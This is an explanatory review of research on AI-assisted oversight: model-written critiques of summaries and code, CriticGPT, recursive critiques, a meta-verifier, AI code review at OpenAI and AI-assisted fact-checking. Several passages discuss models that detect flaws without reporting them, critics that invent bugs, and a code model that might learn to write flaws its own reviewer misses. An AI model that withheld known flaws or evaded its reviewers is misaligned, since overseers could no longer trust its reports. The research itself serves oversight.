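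For the two yes-or-no tasks, the team used the model's probability of answering "yes" as a score. One score estimates how likely a summary is to be flawed, and the other estimates how likely a critique is to be helpful.

The training went in rounds because there had to be summaries before anyone could critique them. Raters first wrote summaries. They then made about 31,000 judgements of whether a summary was flawed and wrote about 15,000 critiques, mostly of the model's own summaries. Finally, they judged nearly 42,000 of the model's critiques. The training did not use reinforcement learning, although McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) later used it to train critics for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

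Saunders and colleagues gave all five jobs to one model because the critic should then be able to find any flaw that the summariser can detect. If the two were different models, a missed flaw might only mean that the critic was the weaker one.

### Looking for flaws with eight suggestions

In the main experiment, raters received a question and a summary and listed as many flaws as they could find, with no time limit. The passages ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, longer than most of the training passages, because the team expected assistance to matter more on longer texts. Each question had three summaries: one written by the model, an honest one written by a rater, and one in which the same rater deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. Six other raters, none of whom had seen the passage, each reviewed one summary, with or without assistance.

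Raters with help saw eight critiques by the model, minus any duplicates, sorted by how helpful the model estimated they were. They could adopt a critique with one click and edit it. They also gave each flaw a severity and each summary a rating from 1 to 7.

Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws. They found flaws in the model's summaries 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and rated those summaries 4.9 on average instead of 5.6. They took slightly longer, but only because they had more to write down. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions, though assisted raters also reported more inaccuracies and more serious flaws.

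In one published case, the narrator of a story finds a co-worker dead. An honest human summary said that the narrator could not see him "at the court". The unassisted rater gave this summary full marks, but the assisted rater adopted the model's critique that the two men work at a golf course. The assisted rater's only criticism of the model's own summary of the story was a vague one, also adopted from the model, that it included "extraneous information not useful for the task".

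Raters also reported more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier trial, they listed an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. Eight critiques may cover more real flaws than four, or people who see more critiques may accept more of them, including wrong ones.

### Why the team planted flaws

Counting flaws does not show whether critiques help raters find real ones. A rater who accepts a misleading critique of a good summary lists one more flaw and lowers the rating, just like a rater who accepts a sound critique of a bad summary. The team could tell these cases apart for the deliberately misleading summaries, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong and had each written a critique exposing the flaw. These writers then checked whether other raters had found that flaw, and judged whether each of the other critiques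 was valid.

| On misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% (± 5) | 45% (± 5) |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 (± 0.07) | 0.96 (± 0.09) |
| Valid critiques of something new | 0.18 (± 0.05) | 0.24 (± 0.06) |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The 18-point gain in the first row is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

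Help did not make raters noticeably less selective (second row), which eases the concern about over-reliance. But raters with help wrote more critiques in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

A question about Azerbaijan's government shows both the benefit of critiques and its limits. The misleading summary claimed that the interior ministry prevents offences by judges, while the honest version said it prevents offences by the police service. The unassisted rater listed two omissions but missed the false claim about judges. The assisted rater adopted a critique that caught it, but did not mention that the summary also credited the Prosecutor's Office with "protecting ordinary citizens". The same phrase appeared in the honest version, so nobody had planted it, and a rater who had examined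 that version said the text contains no such claim.

The gain on planted flaws supports the claim that a critic can bring a hurried rater closer to an attentive one. The critic learned from the same pool of raters that it then helped, and Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as getting those raters to be more careful. They also think a model trained only by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written. The experiment does not test whether a critic can help with flaws that all the raters would miss, which is the situation the proposal is meant for.

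The task was also easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that a rater needs about ten minutes to judge one of these summaries. Help therefore had little room to make a difference, and help that works on an easy task may fail on a hard one. In a forum post with the same title, a former member of the team considers the planted flaws the cleanest test in the study. The post describes the work as probably the best published example of AI helping people judge AI outputs in a realistic setting, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach works in practice.

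### The earlier attempt with comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons, and the team originally wanted to show that critiques help raters choose the better of two summaries. In an experiment reported in an appendix, critiques made raters faster. To measure accuracy, the team treated the combined verdict of five unassisted raters as correct and checked whether one assisted rater came closer to it than one unassisted rater. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been noise. The team gave up on the design because it needed too much labelling.

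This result is the most directly relevant to training, and it is weak. A rater who finds a flaw in one summary still has to decide whether it outweighs the flaws of the other. Human critiques did help, so the format seems sound and the model's critiques were probably not good enough. In a separate test, raters found the model's critiques helpful much less often than human critiques. The standard may also have hidden some of the benefit, because if a critique reveals a flaw that all five unassisted raters missed, an assisted rater who acts on it is counted as wrong.

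The method assumes that critiques are easier to judge than summaries, but the study provides little evidence for this. When raters ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. This does not refute the assumption, because raters could disagree about which of two critiques is more helpful and still agree on whether each is true. But when texts are this short, raters can judge the summary directly, so the advantage of judging a critique instead may be small.

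The team also tried highlighting quotations that supported each critique. This saved raters a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the longest phrases shared by the critique and the text, which needs no trained model, saved almost as much time.

### What a model detects and what its critiques mention

To test how trustworthy an assistant is, Saunders and colleagues compared the flaws a model detects with the flaws its critiques mention. They measured three abilities of the same model: writing an answer (generation, G), telling whether an answer is flawed (discrimination, D), and stating the flaw so that a person can confirm it (critique, C). If D is better than C, the model detects problems that its critiques don't convey.

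These abilities have no common unit, so the team turned each into a way of choosing between answers. Suppose the model writes two summaries for the same question. Under D, the team chooses the summary with the lower flaw score. Under C, the model writes one critique of each summary, a person rates how serious each valid critique is, and the team chooses the summary whose critique is less serious. Under G, the team uses any summary. Raters then compare the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same model.

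With no selection, the win rate is 50%. Perfect selection does not reach 100%, because the ordinary summary is itself one of the N candidates. It is the best of them with probability 1/N, in which case the comparison is a tie and counts as half a win. Otherwise the chosen summary wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore

(1 − 1/N) × 1 + (1/N) × ½ = 1 − 1/(2N)

With two candidates this is 75%. As a made-up example, if D reached 62% and C reached 57%, the gap between discriminating and critiquing would be 5 points out of a possible 25.

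Choosing between answers to the same question has an advantage over measuring how often the model's yes-or-no verdicts are right. A model could get many verdicts right just by recognising difficult questions, where most answers are flawed, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

On summaries, D beat C at every scale the team tested, and the gap stayed about the same from the weakest of five models to the strongest. Raters found the larger models' critiques more helpful, even though those models' summaries were harder to fault, but the larger models were also better at detecting flaws. When the person saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, C rose but still seemed to fall short of D.

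The team also used artificial tasks for which a program could supply the right answers. The gap was positive for a type of logic puzzle, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions. A negative gap is possible because C includes the checker. Even if a model cannot reliably determine whether the third digit of a sum is wrong, it can output the claim that it is, and the checker will reject the claim if it is false. Keeping a person in the procedure provides this advantage if the person can check claims reliably.

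It is less clear what the gap on summaries means for trust. OpenAI concluded that the models detect some problems "that they can't or don't articulate", but the measurement cannot distinguish "can't" from "don't". Nothing in the training rewarded concealment. It is more likely that some flaws are hard to put into words, or that the model had learned to imitate raters who wrote about small flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because a model recognises a particular rater's writing style and guesses from it that a summary is poor, without finding a specific flaw to report in a critique.

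Whatever the cause, the model may have detected a serious flaw even when the rater sees no serious critique. Training on the rater's verdicts could then reward bad summaries whose flaws the critic fails to explain. The size of the gap is uncertain because the win rates for summaries came from human raters, who missed most of the planted flaws when they worked alone.

The team tested whether the model's best critique could replace the person's judgement. Given pairs of honest and misleading summaries, they counted a summary as worse if the model rated the best critique of it as more helpful. Generating more critiques made this method more accurate, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the model's direct flaw score. The helpfulness score may have favoured trivial but correct complaints over serious ones.

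### Whether stronger models have closed the gap

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 measurement on recent models, but several studies have measured something similar. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models, and had experts mark the errors in each. They then asked other models whether each proof was valid and why. One score counted correct verdicts, and a stricter one counted only those whose explanation also matched the experts' analysis. Another model judged whether the explanations matched, and agreed with human experts in 96.7% of cases.

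| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When a rejection counted only if the model gave the right reason, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across the models tested. The drop was largest for the models that rejected the most invalid proofs and smallest for Claude Opus 4.8, which seldom rejected any proof. These results are therefore no evidence that models which detect more invalid proofs are also better at explaining the flaws.

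The drop is not quite the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured, since some of the correct verdicts may have been luck. GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as an error. A model this strict will also reject some invalid proofs for equally poor reasons. Either way, a person who relies on the model faces the same practical problem. For about 18 of every 100 invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 would correctly call the proof invalid but give an inadequate reason, and a careful judge who found that reason baseless might then accept the proof.

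*MMPCBench* (2026) tested five models that write out their reasoning before they respond, using flawed inputs that combined text and images. When a model's reasoning identified the error, its final response didn't mention it 46% of the time. The models were about equally good at detecting errors while reasoning, and differed mainly in how often they reported those errors in the response. This gap should be easier to fix than the one from 2022, because a person or a second model can read the reasoning if the developer makes it available.

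Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to tell whether the model detected an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted a false sum, 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning. The reasoning carried the mistake through to a wrong total of $20, but the model gave the correct final answer of $18 without mentioning the error or its correction anywhere.

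Some of the gap comes from how people ask. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), models pointed out false premises in a question far more often when the instructions told them to check for errors. Without that instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini did so only 4% of the time. Assistants like the one from 2022 avoid this problem because they are always asked for a critique. But asking for a critique doesn't remove every bias. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to endorse faulty reasoning when its final answer is correct, whereas people in the same study still recognised the faults. A critic with this bias would be least useful on work that reaches a plausible conclusion through bad reasoning.

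### Critiques of critiques

If critiques are hard to judge, another critic could examine them. Saunders and colleagues suggested this as a next step, and Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested it with people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. (This is not the team that studied misleading outputs.) The 32 participants, all graduates, worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. At the first level, a participant read two people's answers and reasoning, assessed them, and gave an answer. At the second, a participant also read two such assessments, and so on.

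Accuracy rose at each level. On school mathematics, it rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83% at the first level, 91% at the second and 94% at the third. But each level also uses more people's work, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote that takes the same total effort. Compared with votes among first-level critiques, the second level gained 4 points in mathematics, 1 to 3 points on two reasoning tests, and almost nothing on two reading tests. Each test had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points. These results are weak evidence that a critique of a critique adds something beyond extra labour.

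The team then used the work of two Qwen models in place of the earlier stages, on questions that most participants found too hard. The table gives the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

| Test and model | Alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
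| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People did much better with the models' work than without it, and they usually did better than the answers they were judging, so they were not just copying. At the third level, however, results fell in three of the four cases. Language models working without people gained little from the extra levels. When Qwen2.5-14B assessed one right and one wrong answer, it ended up with the right one only 55.5% of the time, and when both were wrong, it almost never reached the right answer. These were small models without special training in criticism.

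Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did train for it. Their verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the reward depended, apart from a check on format, only on how close this score came to an expert's:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because step 4 skips a detail. A verifier that gives 0.5 because of an imaginary error in step 2 still earns the full reward of 1. The training therefore did nothing to stop the verifier from inventing flaws. So experts marked a set of the verifier's critiques, and the team trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to predict their marks. The team then multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's mark, which reduces it to 0 when the flaw does not exist.

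The average mark for the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the marks came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to earn high marks from it, so part of the rise may be over-optimisation. Experts confirmed that the finished system writes good proofs, including complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is indirect evidence that the critiques used in its training were sound.

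In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier completely replaced human markers. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every flaw it reported. A proof with no confirmed flaw received full marks. Shao and colleagues say that the labels they checked agreed well with experts' judgments. Failing to find a flaw is better evidence that a proof has none after many attempts than after one, but the attempts all come from the same model, so they can all miss the same flaws.

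## Critic models for computer code

Researchers can judge code more reliably than summaries, because they can run a program to see whether it returns the right output, and if they insert a bug themselves, they know exactly what is wrong. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used both advantages to train and test CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. The model takes a request and the program written in response, quotes suspect lines, and comments on what is wrong with them.

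In one published example, ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens a file only if the file is inside the folder "/safedir". Its program checked only whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files outside the folder, such as "/safedir-old/passwords". CriticGPT caught this error but exaggerated some lesser problems in the same program.

The example also shows that running a program can miss problems. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and this program would pass any number of tests with ordinary paths. Tests also rarely measure whether code is readable or does what the user had in mind.

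### Inserting bugs and training the critic

The raters came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The team also asked raters to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement was not strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

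The same rater then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one made from the rater's own bug descriptions. The rater scored each critique on seven-point scales for whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug, and how good it was overall. The team then trained the critic on the overall ratings, using a reward model and reinforcement learning.

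A rater who knows of a bug can check whether the critique mentions it without searching the whole program. Raters agreed more often on whether the critique mentioned the known bug than on any other question, and a bug description also made them agree more often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automatic tests, on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' disagreements produced a poorer reward model.

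Training on inserted bugs also had a cost, because the critic learned to leave out many types of error that raters seldom inserted.

### Thoroughness and invented bugs

A critique with ten comments is more likely than one with two to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets a developer choose the balance between missed bugs and false alarms without retraining the critic.

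The procedure makes the critic begin a quotation from the program, so that it has to comment on some passage. It generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic add a further quotation and comment to each. After four rounds there are 28 critiques to choose from. The procedure selects the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

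where λ sets how much length counts. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.5, and another has five comments and a score of 0.9. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, and the short critique wins. With λ at 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.4, and the long one wins. The setting that the team used for most results gave about four comments per critique.

Nobody knows which setting is best for training. Raters can end up rewarding a faulty program if the critic misses a bug, or marking down a sound one if it invents a bug. To find the best setting, a developer would have to collect ratings at each one, train a model on each set of ratings, and compare the code the models write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, but noted that critics might introduce consistent biases.

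### The critic, the person and the two together

The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than raters who reviewed the code on their own, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to how few comments they wrote, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries. The researchers have no doubt that some people could beat the critic, but the reviewers in this study were the people whose judgments ChatGPT was trained on.

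The team also used naturally occurring bugs, which raters had caught in ChatGPT's answers during its normal training. For these bugs, it added a third arrangement, in which a rater started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Raters often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own.

| On naturally occurring bugs | Person alone | Critic alone | Person with critic |
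|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | Lowest | Higher | About the same as the critic alone |
| Nitpicks and invented bugs | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to a critique by a person alone | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

A person working with the critic was no more thorough than the critic alone, but the pair produced fewer nitpicks and fewer invented bugs at a similar level of thoroughness. The difference in the last row is within the margin of error. People therefore helped mainly by filtering out bad comments, which is useful if false alarms are a serious problem but doesn't catch bugs that the critic misses.

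The errors that matter most for the proposal are those that models make naturally and people overlook. Neither set of bugs represents these errors, because the inserted bugs were artificial, though hard to find, and a person had already found all of the natural ones, which were also easier to find and less severe.

In another experiment, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The critic probably did find real errors, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 24% figure covers only answers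 the critic had flagged, and persuasive false critiques would also have raised it. The answers contained no deliberately inserted bugs against which to check the critiques.

The work on code also complicates the earlier finding that models detect more flaws in summaries than their critiques mention. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A detector's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a critique can reveal, and the team left the question for later work.

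### Choosing the program that works

The team tested more directly whether a critic helps people reach the right verdict. For difficult programming-contest problems, they paired a program that passed all the tests with one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the working program without running either. Some saw a critique of each program.

Raters did slightly better on average with the critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike called this experiment the "real test" and its result "a resounding 'maybe'". Saunders and colleagues' earlier comparison test on summaries was similarly inconclusive.

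The team's method of building the pairs probably put the critic at a disadvantage. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so the team sampled a great many programs to get one that passed. The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and it had only one attempt at each program. More attempts or a stronger model might have produced a clear benefit, and McAleese and colleagues thought the experiment was worth repeating with better critics.

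### Help from a model that cannot solve the problem

A critic has to find the bug, or at least come close. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a kind of help that does not require this. The system rewrites a faulty program as a set of smaller functions, each with a described purpose, and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. This may make the bug easier for a person to find.

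The team measured how much a rewritten program helps by following a person's attempt to repair it:

η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here A is the rewritten program, Aₜ is the person's version of it after t minutes, eval is the share of tests that this version passes, and T is the length of the session. η is the area under the curve of quality over time, so it is higher when the repair is better or faster. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests and the session lasts 30 minutes. If the person fixes it completely after 10 minutes, η is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If the fix takes 25 minutes, η is 0.4 × 25 + 1 × 5 = 15.

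The researchers had people repair versions of the same programs that were divided in different ways, and explain what had helped or hindered them. From these records they chose five pairs, each with a more and a less helpful version, and used them as examples in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 then criticised a first attempt at dividing a program, wrote revisions, and ranked them by how helpful it predicted they would be.

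Thirty programmers, mostly college students, worked a total of 177 hours in the study. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads. The test used 30 contest problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve.

Non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the programs in their original form and 63.3% of the rewritten ones. Experts went from 56.7% to 90%, so non-experts with the rewritten programs did about as well as experts with the originals. Rewriting also let non-experts work 3.3 times as fast, with their repairs passing an average of 68% of tests after 12 minutes instead of 40. It helped little on easy problems.

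The best divisions of a program often put special cases in their own functions. In one problem about piles of objects, two such functions covered special cases, and people quickly noticed that a third case was missing. A fixed rule that turned every loop and condition into a separate function produced the simplest pieces by a standard measure of complexity, but it did not help people much.

GPT-4 gained far less from the same help. On one of the two problem collections, the share of its programs that passed every test rose from 18.3% to 21.7% after it tried to repair the rewritten versions. A model can therefore make a program much easier for a person to fix even when the model cannot fix it.

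The study provides less evidence about how well people judge programs, which is a different task from repairing them. The participants knew that each program was faulty, and a computer scored their repairs against hidden tests, so they did not have to decide when a program was correct. A rater judging a model's work has neither advantage. Wen and colleagues also note that they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

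The study's most important finding for training assistants may be that people could not tell in advance which help would work. When programmers compared two ways of dividing a program without repairing it, the majority vote of three people picked the more helpful one only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time with the examples and 66.7% without them. CriticGPT learned from raters' opinions of critiques, though those raters could refer to an inserted bug, which should have made their opinions more reliable. Still, the finding is a reason to train assistants on how well people perform with their help, where researchers can measure that.

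### Code review at work

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues review before merging. AI systems now write and review many pull requests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI reviewer that OpenAI uses on all its own pull requests. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

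A later paper describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, instead of seeing only the edited lines. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further.

OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

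P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has an even chance of being right, would save four hours of later work if it is right, takes 20 minutes to check, and wastes another 30 minutes if it is wrong. Its expected value is 120 − 20 − 15 = 85 minutes. A comment about a spelling mistake may be certain to be right but still take more time to read than it saves. During training the priorities are reversed, because false alarms take up no programmer's time and a missed bug can teach the model to write more bugs like it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the checker used in training and the reviewer people see as separate systems.

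Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. People found many of the comments worth acting on, but these figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. If 40 pull requests each contain one serious bug and the reviewer flags ten of these bugs, programmers may fix all ten, for an acceptance rate of 100%, while 30 bugs remain.

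Acceptance is also an imperfect sign that a comment is correct. A programmer may make a harmless change to get the review over with, or ignore a true warning because the deadline is close. The very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to tell whether a comment about somebody else's code was right. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that she had several times dismissed a comment on her own code and discovered only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. A less patient programmer would have rejected those comments, which would then have counted as failures in the statistics.

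The same model underlies OpenAI's code reviewer and the system that writes its code, and it might learn to write code with flaws that its own reviews miss. To watch for this, OpenAI compares how often programmers act on the reviewer's comments. They acted on 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by its Codex system and 53% of comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these figures similar and infer that oversight has not weakened in any important way. The inference is shaky because code that evades the reviewer would attract fewer comments, and programmers could still act on the usual share of those.

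They also tested the reviewer on known problems in OpenAI's code. Even with little compute, it found many of the serious ones. It found fewer in model-written code than in human-written code, and reducing its compute lowered its performance more on model-written code. The known problems came from an earlier reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed, so the test cannot reveal bugs that both reviewers and the people missed. OpenAI reports that merged code has needed fewer follow-up fixes, but gives no figure.

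Acceptance rates also vary widely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that programmers adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the code's length and complexity more than the human ones did. OpenAI counts any change after a comment, not just adopted suggestions, so its rate is not directly comparable with this one.

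### How much people still review

Trębacz and colleagues warn that people may treat a clean AI review as a guarantee, and Trębacz said in her talk that some at OpenAI were starting to do so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at another software company, suggests how far this reliance can go. The company's chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers.

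| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments, which most clearly show a person engaging with the code. The share of approvals without comments stayed the same, so their number grew with the volume of work. Late in the study, the company also began to let some pull requests through with only an AI review and automatic approval.

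In open-source projects, by contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. But a recorded review may involve little human judgment. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), an analysis of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Over a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than assessments of its code. People may also read code without commenting, so these records somewhat understate human attention.

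The company that He and colleagues studied saw no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it is consistent with AI reviewers catching most of what hurried people used to catch. But hidden faults could also be building up slowly, because programmers undo a change only after somebody notices the problem. He and colleagues had no data on defects, service failures or how hard the code had become to maintain. A company could test this more directly by inserting known bugs into a sample of changes and counting how many its reviewers catch with and without the AI review.

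## AI help in checking facts

Checking a factual claim, unlike testing a program, means finding a source, deciding whether to trust it, and seeing whether it supports the claim. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), part of Google DeepMind's work on amplified oversight, studies how AI can help with this task. It compares ways of dividing the work between a model and a person, and measures how often the model's help misleads people.

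### The sentences and the checker

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The paper illustrates the task with an answer about why some lakes are green. After mentioning phosphorus and nitrogen, the answer continues, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." A rater sees the whole answer but judges only that sentence.

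Three people specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label. The team dropped any sentence that one of the three thought needed no checking. In this study, "accuracy" means agreement with these labels.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained on fact-checks written by skilled raters. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, explains what they show about each claim, and gives a verdict. A sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is. A program confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the search results. This prevents the checker from inventing quotations, which the model in Wen and colleagues' study did, but the source may still be wrong or irrelevant.

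The team ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. The majority verdict became the checker's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became its confidence. If 24 of 33 outputs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.73. The lowest possible value is 0.5, because there are only two verdicts. This score measures consistency, so a checker that relied on the same false web page every time would give wrong answers with high confidence. On this test set, though, the checker was more accurate when its confidence was higher.

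### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The team recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, to check the sentences without help. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill in fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. An answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, so both caution and mistakes lowered the human scores.

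Jain and colleagues then accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the set. On those 280, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The combination was right on 89.3% of the whole set.

The published percentages show where the gain came from. The checker was right on about 1,513 of the 1,638 sentences it kept. On the remaining 280, it would have been right on about 169, while people were right on about 200:

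(1,513 + 200) / 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

The improvement over the checker alone is therefore about 30 sentences, which is small but statistically significant. It is slightly overstated, because the team chose the 0.62 threshold for giving some of the best results on these same sentences. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the checker alone.

However, this split limits how accurate the results can be. The checker made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that no person reviewed because the checker's confidence was high. Even perfect human verdicts on the 280 sentences that people did review would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The method saves a great deal of labour because people check only one sentence in seven, but it depends on the checker's errors being concentrated where its confidence is low.

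### When a person improves on the AI

People and AI together do not usually outperform the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments that scored performance in different ways, the paper used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

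People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 on this measure. But they fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people were the stronger party, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite produced both outcomes with the same design:

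| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in assisted judgment. The people who worked with CriticGPT were in the less favourable position, because the critic was more thorough than they were.

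Splitting the work by confidence is a way around this problem. The AI checker did better than people over the whole set but worse on the 280 doubtful sentences, so people could help there. The 2024 analysis offers little direct evidence for this approach, because only three of its experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

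Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in 420 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have achieved by itself.

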